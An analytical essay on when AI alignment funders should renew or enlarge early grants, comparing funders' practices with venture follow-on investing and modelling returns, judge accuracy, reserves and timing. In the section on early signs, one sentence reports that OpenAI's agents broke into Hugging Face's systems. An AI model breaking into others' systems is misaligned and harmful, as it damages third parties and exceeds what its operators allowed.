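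Berger also describes a choice much like a venture firm's between follow-ons and new start-ups. Grantmakers can spend their limited time on enlarging grants to existing grantees or on helping new organisations start. In Coefficient Giving's experience, new organisations take far more work per dollar at first but can achieve more later. Berger gives no figures for this, and expected the balance to vary between teams in 2026.

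### How Coefficient Giving stages its grants

Coefficient Giving has published typical grant sizes in several calls for applications. The technical research figures below come from Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025). The governance figures come from Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026. The figures for new organisations come from its *Frequently Asked Questions* about its first call for founders.

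| Type of grant | Typical size | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Technical safety research | $50,000 to $5 million | 6 months to 2 years for a single project |
| AI governance, first grant | $200,000 to $2 million a year | 1 to 2 years |
| New organisation, "pre-seed" | $200,000 to $2 million | 9 to 18 months |
| New organisation, "seed" | $2 million to $20 million | 18 to 36 months |
| New or proven organisation, "scale" | $20 million to $200 million or more | Not given |

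In AI governance, Coefficient Giving considers renewing a first grant, possibly at a larger size, once it has more evidence that the project is succeeding. If the evidence is clear early on, it may offer a "top up" before the first grant ends. It advises previous grantees to first contact the staff member who investigated their last grant.

A grantmaker who argued for a project knows it better than a newcomer would, much like a venture partner on a company's board. But that grantmaker may also find the project hard to drop, as venture firms did with their investments in Guler's research.

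Past success counts most when a grantee wants to do more of the same work. Coefficient Giving sets a higher bar for general support, which an organisation can spend as it likes, and expects the organisation's plans to stay close to what has already worked. It tells organisations that want to try something different to apply for a project grant instead.

Coefficient Giving invites founders whose idea is going well after three months to apply for seed funding of up to $20 million. Good teams don't have to wait long for more money, but three months may be too short to judge a project, as Walk argues about quick venture rounds.

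Decisions have also become quicker. In 2016, Karnofsky and Tuna both had to approve every grant. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), a typical grant now needs approval from one person besides the staff member investigating it. Karnofsky's essay had already set the goal of leaving decisions to the best-informed staff. Coefficient Giving took 12 days from the first conversation to approve a $10 million grant to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an AI safety institute.

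None of these calls guarantees money for a second grant. Unlike a venture fund, Coefficient Giving expects its budget to grow and can pay for renewals out of later money. It also thinks money is worth more to organisations now than in two years, because they need time to hire and plan.

### Funders that make grantees compete again

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which organises grants for the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, treats a request for renewal as a new application. It tells past grantees that earlier funding doesn't guarantee more. Its evaluators change every round, so different people will probably judge the new application. The evaluators rank the projects, and the funder decides how much weight to give each evaluator. New evaluators have no past decision to defend, but they may not know what the previous ones learned about a project.

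SFF also pays out money in two steps. Applicants normally need a small "Speculation Grant" before the evaluators will consider them, and most organisations receive it within a month of approval. The main round takes six to eight months, so the evaluators may see some early results before they decide. SFF can also promise to match outside donations, for example by giving $2 for every $1 from others. This is a little like a venture firm that follows on only when an outsider also invests.

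The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs the Alignment Project with money from companies, charities and other governments. According to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the first round drew more than 800 applications. Staff shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans, then expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. The 60 winners shared about £27 million, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. The institute's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* mentions a project length of four to six months, which seems short for grants averaging about £450,000.

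The institute said in February 2026, when it announced the winners, that applications for another round would open that summer. It now says on its website for *The Alignment Project* that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. Researchers who did well in the first round may therefore have no second round to enter.

### Funders that specialise in small first grants

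The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made more than 820 grants between 2017 and 2026, totalling just under $35 million (*EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*), or about $43,000 each. Its managers mostly worked part-time and also worked in research, policy or running organisations. In 2019 they voted independently and then discussed the applications together. In the comments on *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* (2023), LTFF said that the manager evaluating each grant chose the method, and guessed that managers made explicit numerical estimates for 5% to 20% of grants.

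In 2026 the LTFF's managers decided to close the fund, partly because they thought they could do more good in other work. They could have passed its name on to a new team, but *Closing the LTFF* argues that the fund's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people, and that a new team should earn its own record. LPs face the same problem when a venture firm's best partners leave, since the firm's record may mostly reflect those partners' judgement.

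Up to three-quarters of LTFF's remaining money will go mainly through Lightcone Commons, a new platform that uses SFF's ranking method. Lightcone Commons plans to run a round about every three months, so grantees can return for more funding sooner than at SFF. According to *Lightcone Commons*, evaluators earn 2% of the money they recommend.

The rest of LTFF's money, about $1 million, will provide the initial funding for its successor, the Transformative AI Fund. According to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the new fund's grants will usually be no larger than $150,000, and none will exceed about $1 million for the foreseeable future. A project that outgrows these limits will have to find a larger funder, much as a start-up backed by a small seed fund needs bigger firms for its later rounds.

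Manifund is another source of small grants. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* describes it as an open platform where "regrantors", people with a budget to give away, decide on their own which projects to fund, sometimes within days. Manifund made 234 grants in 2025, worth about $6 million, or an average of about $26,000 each. Since no committee has to agree, a project's chance of a second grant depends largely on whether it can interest a regrantor.

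### From a first grant to a large one

Coefficient Giving has published early and later figures for a few grantees. Its favourite example is MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. In 2019 Coefficient Giving gave $250,000 to a student side project that later became MATS. The first MATS cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. By 2026, according to Berger's letter, MATS had a few dozen full-time staff and ran several cohorts a year, each with about 100 people.

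In 2026, Coefficient Giving renewed its funding of Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress, with $68 million over three years. That is more than twice what it had given Epoch AI over the previous four years, and more than 2.6 times as much per year.

The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA), which teaches machine-learning engineering, grew in the same way on a smaller scale. Open Philanthropy gave it some support in November 2023. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* lists a further £245,895 in July 2024 and a grant of £845,790, 3.4 times as much, six months later.

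Funders sometimes initiate larger grants. Coefficient Giving encourages its strongest grantees to propose bigger budgets for computing power and salaries. It names Epoch and Redwood Research, a technical research lab, as results of this approach. Its staff recently recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years.

These histories can't show how often a first grant leads to a larger one, because only organisations that won a renewal have a second grant to report, and Coefficient Giving chose MATS, Epoch and Redwood as success stories. The $160 million grant to Resolution, a new organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving, doesn't fit the pattern. Coefficient Giving made the grant because it had great confidence from the start in the group's plan to scale up rigorous alignment research.

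Refusals are harder to trace because funders protect applicants. *The Grant Decision Boundary* describes applications that LTFF narrowly accepted or rejected, but fictionalises the details. One was for a six-month stipend to continue independent AI safety research. Grantees can also lose support for reasons unrelated to their work, as the closure of LTFF and the Alignment Project's change of plan show.

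### Did early judgements turn out to be right?

Few published studies seem to compare alignment funders' early judgements with later results. In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, Wildeford (2016) proposed counting Open Philanthropy's hits and offered $1,500 towards the work. A decade later, funders still mostly point to individual successes.

Berger writes that many of Coefficient Giving's most important grantees "didn't start off looking that way at all". Kerr and colleagues similarly found that a successful venture firm's first scores were almost uncorrelated with returns. But Berger was looking back at grantees that had done well, and an unpromising start may have been even more common among those that failed. The remark also doesn't show how much the funder had learned by the time it decided on a second grant.

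MATS reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. That is encouraging, but MATS accepts only 4% to 7% of applicants, and many of those it accepts might have found such work without it. Comparing alumni with applicants who narrowly missed a place would give a better idea of the program's effect.

LTFF's published records are more useful for a retrospective. In *Long-Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019), its managers explained their reasons for each grant in a set totaling $923,150, and a researcher could compare those reasons with what the grantees went on to do. A former manager's *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* is mostly about slow replies and other problems for applicants, and refers readers to grant reports like that one for the fund's impact.

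### Is money still scarce?

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* gives estimates for other funders too:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400m | $1,000m |
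| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $350m |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m |
| SFF | $35m | $30m |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $20m |
| Manifund | $6m | $6m |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $4m |

These estimates add up to about $540 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026, so funding has roughly tripled in a year. The totals are rough because they count some money twice when one funder gives through another, and because the figure for Longview is double its results for the first half of the year. The 2025 estimate for Coefficient Giving is higher than its own figure, probably because the estimate covers a wider range of grants. Many of the largest grants run for several years, so grantees won't spend all of this money in 2026.

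Much more funding may follow. The Transformative AI Fund's founders cite an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that wealth from AI could increase what donors intend to give, across all causes, by $37 billion to $100 billion a year. The founders think the field has too few organisations able to use such sums.

Other funders see different shortages. Coefficient Giving believes there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that a lack of staff is the main limit on its own impact. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post recruiting for Coefficient Giving, also argues that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars, but very few advisers can find and check projects for them. The LTFF manager who announced the fund's closure disagrees, and thinks the field most needs people who notice important ideas that others have missed.

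Some of these views serve the interests of the people who hold them, since the Transformative AI Fund is raising money for new organisations and Coefficient Giving is hiring grantmakers. Berger wrote in March 2026 that funding still fell well short of the opportunities across Coefficient Giving's causes, and Coefficient Giving still expects to turn down good proposals. But if skilled people are now scarcer than money, a larger grant to a successful organisation can hold back a new one even when the funder could afford both, because the two organisations may need to hire the same researchers.

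## When should an alignment funder put more money into an early success?

A funder should put more money into an early success when the next dollar will do more good there than in the best new project available. A good start shows only that the money already spent was probably well spent.

### Where the venture comparison fails

Good news usually makes a start-up's shares more expensive, but a grant has no share price. A promising first year might raise a project's chance of an important result from 10% to 20%, while a second year of the same team's work would cost about as much as the first. In this respect, the case for follow-on funding is stronger for a donor than for an investor.

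Ownership has the opposite effect, because a fund that buys twice as many shares collects twice as much when the company is sold, even if the company would have done just as well without the money. A donor who doubles a grant gains only the additional work that the extra money makes possible. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund compares itself to a venture capital firm, but according to *Our grantmaking process*, it considers how a project would use more funding as well as how cost-effective its existing work is.

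This distinction explains some disagreements about successful alignment groups. In a comment on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, the writer Scott Alexander named five organisations, including METR, Apollo and MATS, that could do some good with another $10 million, and asked why they weren't fully funded. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient Giving, replied that a group can have good uses for more money that still return less than Coefficient Giving wants.

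### Doubling a budget or starting something new

Suppose a project has received $2 million and now has a 20% chance of an important result, or "hit". The funder can double the project's budget or give $2 million to a new project with a 10% chance. If a project's value grows in proportion to its budget raised to the power p, doubling the budget adds

20% × (2^p − 1)

of a hit. If p is 0.5, so that value grows with the square root of the budget, doubling it adds 0.41 × 20%, or 8.3% of a hit. The new project adds 10%, so it is the better choice even though it is half as likely to succeed. If p is 0.8, doubling the budget adds 14.8% and the existing project wins. The two options are equal when p is about 0.58.

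Larger increases are harder to justify, because each extra dollar adds less than the one before.

| Size of the new budget | Lowest p at which expansion matches new projects |
|---|---|
| Slightly larger | 0.50 |
| 2 times | 0.58 |
| 3 times | 0.63 |
| 10 times | 0.74 |

A funder could therefore be right to double a project's budget even if multiplying it by ten would be a mistake. Nobody seems to have measured p for alignment research. Most studies of scientists found diminishing returns, so p is probably below 1, but they don't show whether it is above or below 0.58 for an alignment group.

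Salaries are a grant's closest equivalent to a share price, and a rise in them can change whether more funding is worthwhile. If a budget doubles but salaries rise by 25%, the project can employ only 60% more people. With p at 0.8, the larger budget then adds 9.1% of a hit instead of 14.8%, unless better pay also attracts better researchers.

The choice also depends on whether there is a good new project to fund. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote that its staff had been surprised by how few excellent projects were ready for funding. If the best new project has only a 5% chance of success, doubling the old project's budget is better even when p is 0.5.

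Staff time may matter more than money, because new projects take much more of it than renewals. Suppose a new project takes 100 hours of a grantmaker's time and a renewal takes 20. With p at 0.5, the new project adds 0.1 percentage points per hour and the larger renewal adds 0.4. A funder with unspent money and overworked staff should choose the renewal, even though it adds less per dollar. Muehlhauser's team has made the opposite choice, closing an open call for applications so that staff could look for founders.

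### If another donor would pay

A grant achieves less if someone else would have made it. Suppose again that p is 0.8 and doubling the budget adds 14.8% of a hit, but there is a 50% chance that another donor would have supplied the same $2 million. If that donor would have, the grant only frees their money for their next choice. If that choice adds 4% of a hit, the grant is worth 9.4% on average (half of 14.8% plus half of 4%), slightly less than the new project. If it is as good as the new project, the grant is worth 12.4%.

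Small donors should therefore be wary of topping up organisations that a large funder is about to renew. Coefficient Giving says it can typically recommend grants to outside donors that are two to five times as cost-effective as the marginal AI safety grants of Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, partly because Good Ventures isn't well placed to support some areas and organisations. Coefficient Giving has an interest in this estimate because it wants more donors to join it, but it is unusual for a large funder to rate its own marginal grants as less cost-effective.

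### Projects that would close without a renewal

Renewing a grant and enlarging it are separate decisions. Suppose the project with a 20% chance needs another $2 million to finish. If it closed instead, its chance of a hit would fall only to 2%, because its papers and code would still be useful. The renewal then adds 18 percentage points, far more than the new project, whatever p is. It would be worth making at any price up to $3.6 million.

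Large renewals often combine the decision to keep a grantee open with the decision to expand it. Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI a three-year renewal of $68 million. Three years at the old yearly rate would have cost at most about $26 million. The case for keeping Epoch AI open supports only that amount, and the other $42 million or more is justified only if expanding Epoch AI is a better use of the money than funding new projects.

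Closing a project may also do less harm than it seems if its researchers would do equally useful work at other alignment groups. The funder then loses little beyond the time it takes them to move. A smaller final grant can pay for them to write up their results and look for jobs.

A project's failure to attract other funders is a warning sign, as is a start-up's reliance on an inside round. *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a careers guide from 80,000 Hours, says adverse selection is a real problem because others may have passed over a proposal for good reasons. But the warning is weaker than in venture capital, where many investors compete for good deals. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that there are perhaps 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers in the world. Muehlhauser's reply to Alexander gives innocent reasons why a good group might lack money. For example,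 it might have found a use for more money only after its last grant, or it might be waiting for someone to have time to assess it.

### How much can early signs reveal?

A start-up's investors can watch its revenue, but Coefficient Giving warns founders that nonprofits have no such measure of whether their work is succeeding. Funders therefore have to rely on indirect signs such as papers, new staff, use by AI companies and praise from other researchers.

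Praise can be unreliable evidence of a project's quality. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety to score 135 research proposals, all written by an AI model. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed it in two pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussion, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

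Discussion didn't raise agreement overall, and the two pairs agreed on 49% of comparisons afterwards. But in the 65 of 353 comparisons where a researcher was strongly confident after the discussion, the other pair agreed 68% of the time. Baig and colleagues then built a test from 92 comparisons in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points higher out of five. Other researchers agreed with those judgments an estimated 77% of the time.

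Agreement is not the same as accuracy, but it gives a rough idea of it. If two judges are each right with probability a, and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree with probability

a² + (1 − a)²

Judges who agree 53% of the time are then right about 62% of the time, and those who agree 68% of the time are right 80% of the time. Judges who share mistaken beliefs would agree more often without being more accurate.

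The choice between an old project and a new one depends heavily on how accurate the judge is. The next table shows how a favourable verdict changes the chance of a hit for a project that starts at 10%, assuming the judge recognises good and bad projects equally well.

| Source of the good news | Chance of a hit afterwards | p needed to justify doubling the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Judge who is right 62% of the time | 15% | 0.72 |
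| The early results assumed above | 20% | 0.58 |
| Judge who is right 80% of the time | 31% | 0.41 |

Grantmakers deciding on a renewal should do better than the researchers in the experiment, who judged proposals before anyone had done the work. Those researchers spent only about ten minutes reading and discussing each proposal, by one commenter's calculation on the LessWrong post about *TASTE*. However, a year of results won't resolve every disagreement. About 23% of the disagreements in the experiment came from different expectations, such as how widely a technique would work, and evidence can settle some of those. Another 21% arose because researchers gave different weights to importance, novelty and the chance of success.

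Written work is also becoming a weaker sign of ability. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* analyses a test in which 393 applicants to its 2026 summer programme assessed an imaginary research direction. Mentors ranked 47% of the applicants with top-category scores as people they might accept, compared with 12% of those with bottom-category scores. But the 24 applicants whom MATS flagged for misusing AI tools scored as high on average as the top category. Someone using the scores to tell a random ranked applicant from a random unranked one would have been right about 63% of the time. That figure measures agreement with mentors, since nobody yet knows which applicants will do good research.

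New staff are a somewhat better sign than papers, because people who join a project risk part of their careers on it, though any group with a large grant can hire. Use by an AI company may be the most convincing sign, since the company suffers if the work is poor. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought in Redwood Research as one of two outside investigators after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But companies may prefer methods that are cheap or make them look good, and theoretical work could take years to become useful to them.

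A field may look successful and still have been a poor use of talent. Mechanistic interpretability, which studies how AI models compute their answers, became one of the most popular parts of alignment research. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, wrote in a reply to *Dan Braun's Shortform* (Braun, 2026) that it was probably bad for AI safety overall, because the people working on it could have done something better. Shlegeris leads a group with a rival approach, and other researchers may reasonably disagree, but a funder can't tell who is right from the field's papers and new staff.

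### When funding creates the success it rewards

A funder's own money can produce the signs of success that later persuade it to give more. Suppose two equally able teams receive $500,000 and $2 million, and output grows with the square root of the budget. The second team produces twice as many papers as the first, but half as many per dollar. Judging by total papers therefore overrates the second team, and judging by papers per dollar underrates it. To compare the teams' ability, the funder would have to divide each team's output by the square root of its budget.

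The first grant can also attract other donors and job applicants, much as winning one Dutch science grant helped researchers win later ones. The interest of those donors and applicants therefore isn't fully independent evidence that the project is good.

Grantmakers sometimes also help design the work. According to 80,000 Hours, Julian Hazell suggested that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, start a fellowship, and made a grant for it while working at Coefficient Giving. The advice may have been excellent, but a grantmaker who helped invent a project is badly placed to judge whether it deserves a second grant, and so are experts whose salaries depend on the same funder.

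### Fewer, larger grants or more, smaller ones

People who favour concentration often argue that strong teams are scarce, so spreading money beyond them pays for weaker research. Coefficient Giving wants to fund teams it believes in "generously", though it doesn't think every organisation should grow. One reply is that the shortage partly reflects where funders look. Muehlhauser lists dozens of projects that the field needs but that have attracted no good applications, and says that recruiting founders for such projects has gone well so far.

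Fixed costs are a better argument for a larger grant. Suppose an organisation spends $500,000 of its $2 million budget on accounts, legal work and management, and these costs don't rise as it grows. Doubling its budget raises research spending from $1.5 million to $3.5 million, or 2.33 times as much. Even if value grows only with the square root of research spending, the larger grant adds 10.5% of a hit, slightly more than the new project would add. Because of fixed costs, Coefficient Giving suggests that some founders would do better to start a team inside an existing organisation. But growing organisations need more managers, and small groups can share administrative costs through a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that handles their money and legal paperwork.

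Researchers also need secure jobs. They may turn down alignment work if their salary depends on a new application every year, and 80,000 Hours points out that people can lose their jobs when a grantmaker declines to renew. This supports longer grants more than larger ones. A three-year grant at the same yearly budget provides security without expanding the project, though it commits the funder for longer if the project goes wrong.

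The case for spreading money across more projects is strongest when signs of quality are unreliable, because a favourable report is then only weak evidence that an existing project is better than a new one. In the table above, praise from a judge who is right 62% of the time justifies doubling a project's budget only if returns diminish quite slowly. But poor judgement also makes it harder to choose new projects, and a project that has run for a year has at least produced some work to examine.

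Braun argues that jobs and funding in AI safety work against ambitious research. A fund that mostly enlarges early successes would probably discourage such research further, because ambitious projects take longer to show results. Funding untested ideas also helps the funder find projects worth expanding. Suppose one new project in ten turns out to have a 50% chance of a hit. With p at 0.5, doubling that project's budget adds 20.7%, which is 10.7 percentage points more than another new project would add. The possibility of finding such a project raises the value of each first grant from 10% to about 11%. Shlegeris, by contrast, thinks ambition made interpretability research worse, because people claimed more progress than they had made. A small grant to answer a clear question limits the risk of such overclaiming.

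New groups have fewer sources of funding than established ones. *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps* argues that many funders require long track records or support only narrow, well-established areas. The post was raising money for the Long-Term Future Fund, which has since decided to close, so the gap may now be wider. *Project Tailwind*, Coefficient Giving's call for founders, similarly describes critical, basic problems that nobody has taken responsibility for. New groups may turn out to be worse than existing ones at solving these problems, but a larger grant to a group working on something else won't solve them.

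These arguments support different policies for different projects. Fixed costs justify funding a small organisation until it reaches an efficient size. After that, the case for spreading money across more projects is stronger.

### Choosing people who choose projects

Choosing a regrantor is the true parallel to choosing a venture firm, because the donor wants to know whether someone who chose well before will also choose well among new projects.

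Suppose regrantors' true hit rates average 10% and typically differ from it by about 6.5 percentage points. One regrantor has made ten grants, and three were hits. If all regrantors were equally good, about 7% of them would still do at least that well by luck. With a standard statistical model of how the rates vary, the best estimate of this regrantor's true rate is

(2 + hits)/(20 + grants) = 5/30, or about 17%

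and not the 30% in the record. That is still very useful. At 17%, $2 million spent on this regrantor's next new project is worth more than doubling the budget of the existing project, even if p is 0.8.

But the donor has to decide what counts as a success. In venture capital, access to popular start-ups is valuable because they make money for whoever owns their shares. A regrantor's access to popular projects is worth much less, because those projects would probably have found money anyway. A donor should give a regrantor the most credit for funding good projects that others had rejected or hadn't noticed. Later grants from larger funders are a poor measure of success, just as a higher valuation in a start-up's next round doesn't guarantee a profitable sale.

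A regrantor with a good record may also do worse with a much larger budget. Choosing ten $50,000 projects well is little evidence that the regrantor can choose a $5 million one well, and the regrantor has limited time to find more small ones. Unlike a venture firm, a regrantor can't use a good record to charge higher fees, so the donor's projects get the whole gain until the budget becomes too large.

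### How rapid AI progress changes the cost of waiting

Waiting for better evidence makes sense if little changes in the meantime. Suppose a project with a 20% chance of a hit keeps running at its present size for another year. There is a 40% chance that its estimated chance of a hit will then have risen to 40%, and a 60% chance that it will have fallen to about 7%. If p is 0.8, doubling the budget now adds 14.8 percentage points. A funder who waits can double the budget if the project looks better, which adds 29.6 points, or fund a new project if it looks worse, which adds 10. Waiting therefore adds 17.9 points on average.

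That advantage disappears if a year's delay makes the extra work 17% less valuable. A funder shouldn't wait, then, if it sees a 20% chance that powerful AI will arrive within the year and make the research too late to matter. Coefficient Giving has set up a team to plan for AI that transforms the world within a few years, though it thinks most of its work is worth doing even if that takes much longer.

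A slow funding decision can also prevent a project from starting. Catherine Brewer of Coefficient Giving told 80,000 Hours about two researchers who were leaving a major AI company and received money to start an organisation. Both had other job offers, and Brewer thinks they probably would not have started it if the decision had taken longer.

An expected increase in donations is another reason to spend early. Reid (2026) argues in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* that if much more money is coming to global health, the best opportunities there will be scarcer later. The same reasoning applies to alignment, where funders also expect a large increase.

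But some research will become cheaper if funders wait. In Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor discuss why spending on AI labour could be valuable once AI is advancing very rapidly. If an AI system can soon run a project's experiments at a tenth of the cost, a three-year grant to hire people for that work is poor value. Funding to recruit a team, build trust with a government or set up an institute is harder to postpone, because this work takes time however capable AI becomes.

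### A procedure for renewals

A funder can turn these comparisons into a routine that takes only a few extra hours for most grants.

1. When making the first grant, write down which results would justify a second one, and tell the grantee. 80,000 Hours has heard of grantees who were shocked to lose their funding because they hadn't understood that they were doing badly. A funder can also promise more money in advance if the project reaches certain milestones.
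2. At renewal, ask for separate budgets for finishing the work, continuing at the same size and growing. Estimate what each adds, and what would happen if the funder refused.
3. Compare each increase with the best new grant that the funder has actually found, counting staff time if that is scarcer than money.
4. For large increases, ask someone who didn't recommend the first grant to judge the project before hearing its grantmaker's opinion. The two should then discuss it, and treat their agreement as strong evidence only if both are confident. In August 2026, the best AI model matched the labels in *TASTE* only 60% of the time, so an AI reviewer isn't yet a good substitute. The funder can instead ask another donor to pay part of the cost, ideally one who decides before learning what the first funder thinks.
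5. Record the probability of specific results, such as an AI company adopting the method within 18 months, and check the forecasts later. Do this for refused renewals too. Otherwise the funder will learn only from projects it liked.

A funder should base its reserves on the renewals it expects to make, not on a fixed share of its budget. Suppose it makes ten first grants of $2 million each. It expects three to deserve a renewal that nobody else will fund, two at $2 million and one at $4 million, so it should reserve about $8 million. A venture fund that made the same first investments and kept half its money for follow-ons would reserve $20 million. If the alignment funder will receive a new budget before some of these grants end, it can reserve less than $8 million.

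A funder whose income depends on AI companies' share prices should be more careful. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely leading AI companies are to lose around 80% of their value within two years. One respondent quoted an AI model's estimate of 10% but would have guessed higher. Another thought money for safety would matter much less after such a crash, because AI would advance more slowly. Even so, the projects that would close without a renewal would need money just as donors had less to give. The funder can protect them by keeping the $8 million in cash or short-term bonds.
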